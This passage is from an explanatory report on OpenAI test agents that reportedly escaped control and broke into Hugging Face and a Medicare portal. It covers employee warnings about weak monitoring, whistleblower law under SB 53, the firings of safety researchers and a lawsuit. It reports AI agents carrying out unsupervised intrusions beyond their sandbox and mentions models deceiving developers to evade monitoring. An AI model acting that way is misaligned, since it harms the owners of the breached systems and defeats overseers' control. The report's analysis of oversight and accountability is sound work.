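The public record also leaves out disasters, which has the opposite effect. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim of New Jersey worried that companies may never report many incidents involving AI agents, leaving policymakers unaware of the full scale of the problem. Some warnings that seem to have come to nothing may have preceded a break-in that nobody disclosed or even noticed. OpenAI did not know for months that one of its agents had breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, so an executive reviewing a spring warning about monitoring in early July could have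 wrongly concluded that nothing had come of it.

OpenAI could answer much of this with its own records. It presumably knows what concerns staff raised about testing before July and how managers responded. The employees are right to call it a pattern if managers answered most of those concerns by citing the release schedule. If most of the concerns led to changes, the two emails were an important exception.

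## Whether OpenAI employees can raise such warnings safely and be heard

OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that the company has internal channels for raising safety issues. OpenAI's public *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, sets the rules for those channels and lists weaknesses in monitoring among the concerns that staff should raise.

### What happens to a safety concern inside OpenAI

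OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy. Someone who reports it should normally hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people in the meantime. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm somebody. The process for safety concerns is looser and has no deadlines.

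OpenAI wants staff to discuss safety in the ordinary course of work, because the questions often require a lot of background knowledge. Anyone who isn't comfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team. They can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to the web page presenting its *Raising Concerns Policy*.

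Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the right people are already making the decision, and leave it with them. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation, and it warns staff that they may not be satisfied with the result.

This process would probably have done little to help the two employees. Compliance checks whether the right decision makers have enough information, and it could easily have decided that the executives the employees had emailed were the right people and knew enough. The board's committee could have overruled the executives, but Compliance decides whether a concern reaches the committee.

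The policy bans retaliation and allows staff to report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. But OpenAI counts media leaks as misconduct, so whoever showed the two employees' emails to the Times took a risk that the employees had not taken by writing them.

AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies usually create no rights an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers probably tell a manager first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than going to the government.

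### Whom SB 53 protects

California has turned some of these promises into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can report breaches of SB 53 to the attorney general.

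The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, thefts of a model that lead to injury or property damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

A covered employee can report that the company has broken SB 53, or report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's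 control.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but newspapers are not on the list.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees when they report a violation of SB 53, but only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI also finds it unclear who counts as covered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow and criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies.

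The law still gives employees meaningful protection. If an employee can show that a protected report probably contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. This standard is much harder than the one companies normally have to meet. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, and a judge can order relief before the case ends.

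Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

OpenAI's policy doesn't promise monthly updates on safety concerns. The company may send them anyway, or it may have a separate procedure for reports under SB 53.

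### Whether the emails were a protected disclosure

Suppose the two employees had sued under SB 53 after being punished for their emails. (There is no report that OpenAI did punish them.) A court would have to work through these conditions:

| Condition | Likely answer | Unknown fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 was in force | Probably yes | Whether they wrote after the start of 2026 |
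| The sender was a covered employee | Unclear | Their jobs |
| The recipient counts | Almost certainly yes | Which executives received the emails |
| The emails concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Unclear | The text of the emails and OpenAI's published commitments |

Someone who ran hacking tests or designed monitors for them would have a good claim to be a covered employee, but an engineer from another department who was merely worried would not.

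Showing a specific danger is the hardest condition to meet. As far as the Times reported, the employees complained about inadequate monitoring and didn't describe a disaster, which a court might find too vague to be a "specific" danger. But the July intrusion was the kind of event SB 53 describes, an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, even though the known damage looks far smaller than $1 billion. The actual damage also matters less than what the employees had reason to fear when they wrote. If they had explained that agents trained to hack could escape and attack hospitals or banks while nobody was watching, they would have had a strong case.

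The employees might have been protected even if their warnings did not involve a catastrophe. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor models during testing, employees who reported that it wasn't doing so would have been reporting a violation, and the law would have protected them whatever their job. That protection is doubtful because the April 2025 version of the framework was mostly about safeguards before release. The employees would still have had a case if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking its commitments.

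If SB 53 protected the emails, OpenAI could not legally have punished the senders or enforced a contract that forbade such warnings. But the law would not have required the company to improve the monitoring or even reply.

The employees might have achieved more with an anonymous report. Monthly updates are required for reports made through the anonymous channel, so ordinary emails to executives probably don't trigger them. If one of the two employees had been a covered employee and had used that channel on April 1, OpenAI would have owed that person updates in May, June and early July. Assuming the quarterly disclosures to directors follow calendar quarters, the directors would have seen the report by the end of June, before the agents got out on July 8. Even if the directors had sided with the executives, OpenAI would have had to keep telling the employee that nothing had changed.

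### Federal proposals

No general federal law protects private-sector workers who warn about AI. Existing laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and running a badly monitored test may not be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion as an example and concludes that it's unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and reported it to a government body.

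Their preferred remedy is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that federal law has used for government employees for decades. The bill lacks SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion, so it would have given the two employees a better chance of protection. They would still have had to report a specific danger, and a general complaint about monitoring may not qualify.

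In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended them to contractors. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so an amendment to it is more likely to pass than a standalone bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

The defense bill was still moving through Congress in mid-October. The full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The amendment can help only if it gets into the final text, and even then it would come too late for emails sent in the spring.

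### The October firings

On October 1, two days after the Times published its report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI reportedly fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounted.

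No known evidence shows that any of the three fired employees wrote the emails, and their open letter of October 8 mentions neither the emails nor the Times's report. The timing of the firings could still suggest a connection, particularly because Korbak and Balesni both worked on monitoring the reasoning of AI models.

The three had different jobs and gave different accounts of what happened:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the intrusion. He said the company told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
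- Wang, who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. By the letter's account, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter maintains that he coordinated this with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

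Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information to The Information, a news site that had written about a less monitorable technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumors about a board-level memo but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. But it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

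The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI considers its policies clear, but the three researchers wrote that the company was still working out its policies for the METR investigation while they were doing the work. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the rules it believes they broke, without revealing what they shared. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they are also defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing other staff or the information it wants to protect.

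### Whether the firings deter other warnings

OpenAI has good reasons to protect confidential information. Outsiders have broken into its systems, and in October federal agents arrested one of its engineers in a suspected spying case. If raising a safety concern made an employee immune from discipline, the company could not enforce its rules against anyone who had once complained. Under SB 53, a judge can protect a whistleblower but cannot stop the company from punishing that employee for unrelated conduct.

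SB 53 would also do little to help the three if the only issue is what they told outsiders, because METR is a nonprofit, not a government authority or a superior at OpenAI. The law would help them if they had warned their superiors about a catastrophic risk and the company then used its rules on information as a pretext to punish them. Their letter doesn't describe a specific warning of that kind or make a legal claim.

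A firing can frighten other employees even if it was justified, because they have to guess at the reason. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. The warning about outside groups is more convincing than the one about raising concerns. The reasons OpenAI reportedly gave her and Korbak concern a colleague's email and communication with an outside group, so staff who work with METR have obvious cause to be nervous. Someone who only wants to email an executive about a badly monitored test has less cause, unless they believe OpenAI's stated reasons are false.

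Some staff may well believe that, because of earlier cases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, and the company backed down only after press coverage. As Sayidali and colleagues also recount, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right.

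There is little direct evidence of fear, and it comes mostly from the letter, in which three people who had just lost their jobs described how their former coworkers felt. The firings did not silence everybody, since more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Axios for its November story. But those people were talking to a reporter, and if the firings made staff distrust the internal channels, one would expect fewer reports to Compliance and more to the press. Because a reporter can't pause a test, that would be bad for OpenAI too.

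OpenAI could check this by counting the safety concerns that reached Compliance before and after October 1. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. The summary will be anonymous and may combine reports from several companies, so it probably won't show what happened at OpenAI.

The letter's requests are modest compared with the accusations around it. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked the company to keep its models monitorable. Clear rules on outside contacts would also help OpenAI protect confidential information, because employees can't reliably follow unclear rules.

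Before October, the main difficulty seems to have been getting a warning acted on, since the two employees who wrote to top executives apparently kept their jobs.

### The lawsuit over the intrusion

On September 29, the day of the Times report, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing someone else's computer, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission." LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

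*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. Under a California law in force since January 1, anyone who developed or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that it acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be LASST's biggest problem. Ruling out one defense doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

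The emails would be only weak evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into computers. They could show that top executives knew the monitoring was inadequate, but executives could have known that without knowing about the break-ins. OpenAI's own timeline is better evidence, because it shows that staff noticed agents misbehaving in May and June.

### What a written warning can prove

A prior warning is more useful in a negligence case than in one based on the computer crime law, as LASST's reported claims are. A negligence claim would normally have to come from somebody the agents harmed, such as Hugging Face. That plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused the damage.

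The warning bears mainly on the second point. One common test, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring the hacking tests would have cost $2 million and would have prevented a break-in costing $50 million. (Both numbers are invented.) Going without monitoring would then be careless if the chance of such a break-in was above 4%.

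Without the emails, OpenAI could argue that nobody had reason to think the chance was nearly that high. A plaintiff could use them to show that two employees had told executives about the gap and that a known precaution was available. The executives' reply would matter as much, because it would show what they weighed against the danger. A jury would probably be more forgiving of a reply that explained why the sandbox was safe than of one that mentioned only the release date.

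A warning from before the accident is especially useful to a plaintiff because California courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to repairs made afterward. A jury might therefore never hear OpenAI's August decision to monitor all such tests presented as an admission, though it looks like one to an ordinary reader.

An email can show that executives received a warning, even if the warning was partly wrong. A plaintiff would need other evidence that the monitoring was poor and that better monitoring would have stopped the agents. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that better monitoring would not have stopped them, because staff had let a test continue after the June alert, though that argument would be awkward for the company.

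All of this depends on someone obtaining the emails themselves, not just the headline that Marcus expects to feature in court. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman on October 29 brought up the warnings, but their letter is not a subpoena, and Altman can answer it without handing anything over. It is unclear whether any court or regulator has demanded the emails. LASST could ask for them if its case goes forward, since each side in a lawsuit has to produce relevant documents. California's attorney general might also want them, because they could show whether executives knew that OpenAI was falling short of its published commitments. Only that office can seek the penalties in SB 53, which are up to $1 million per violation.
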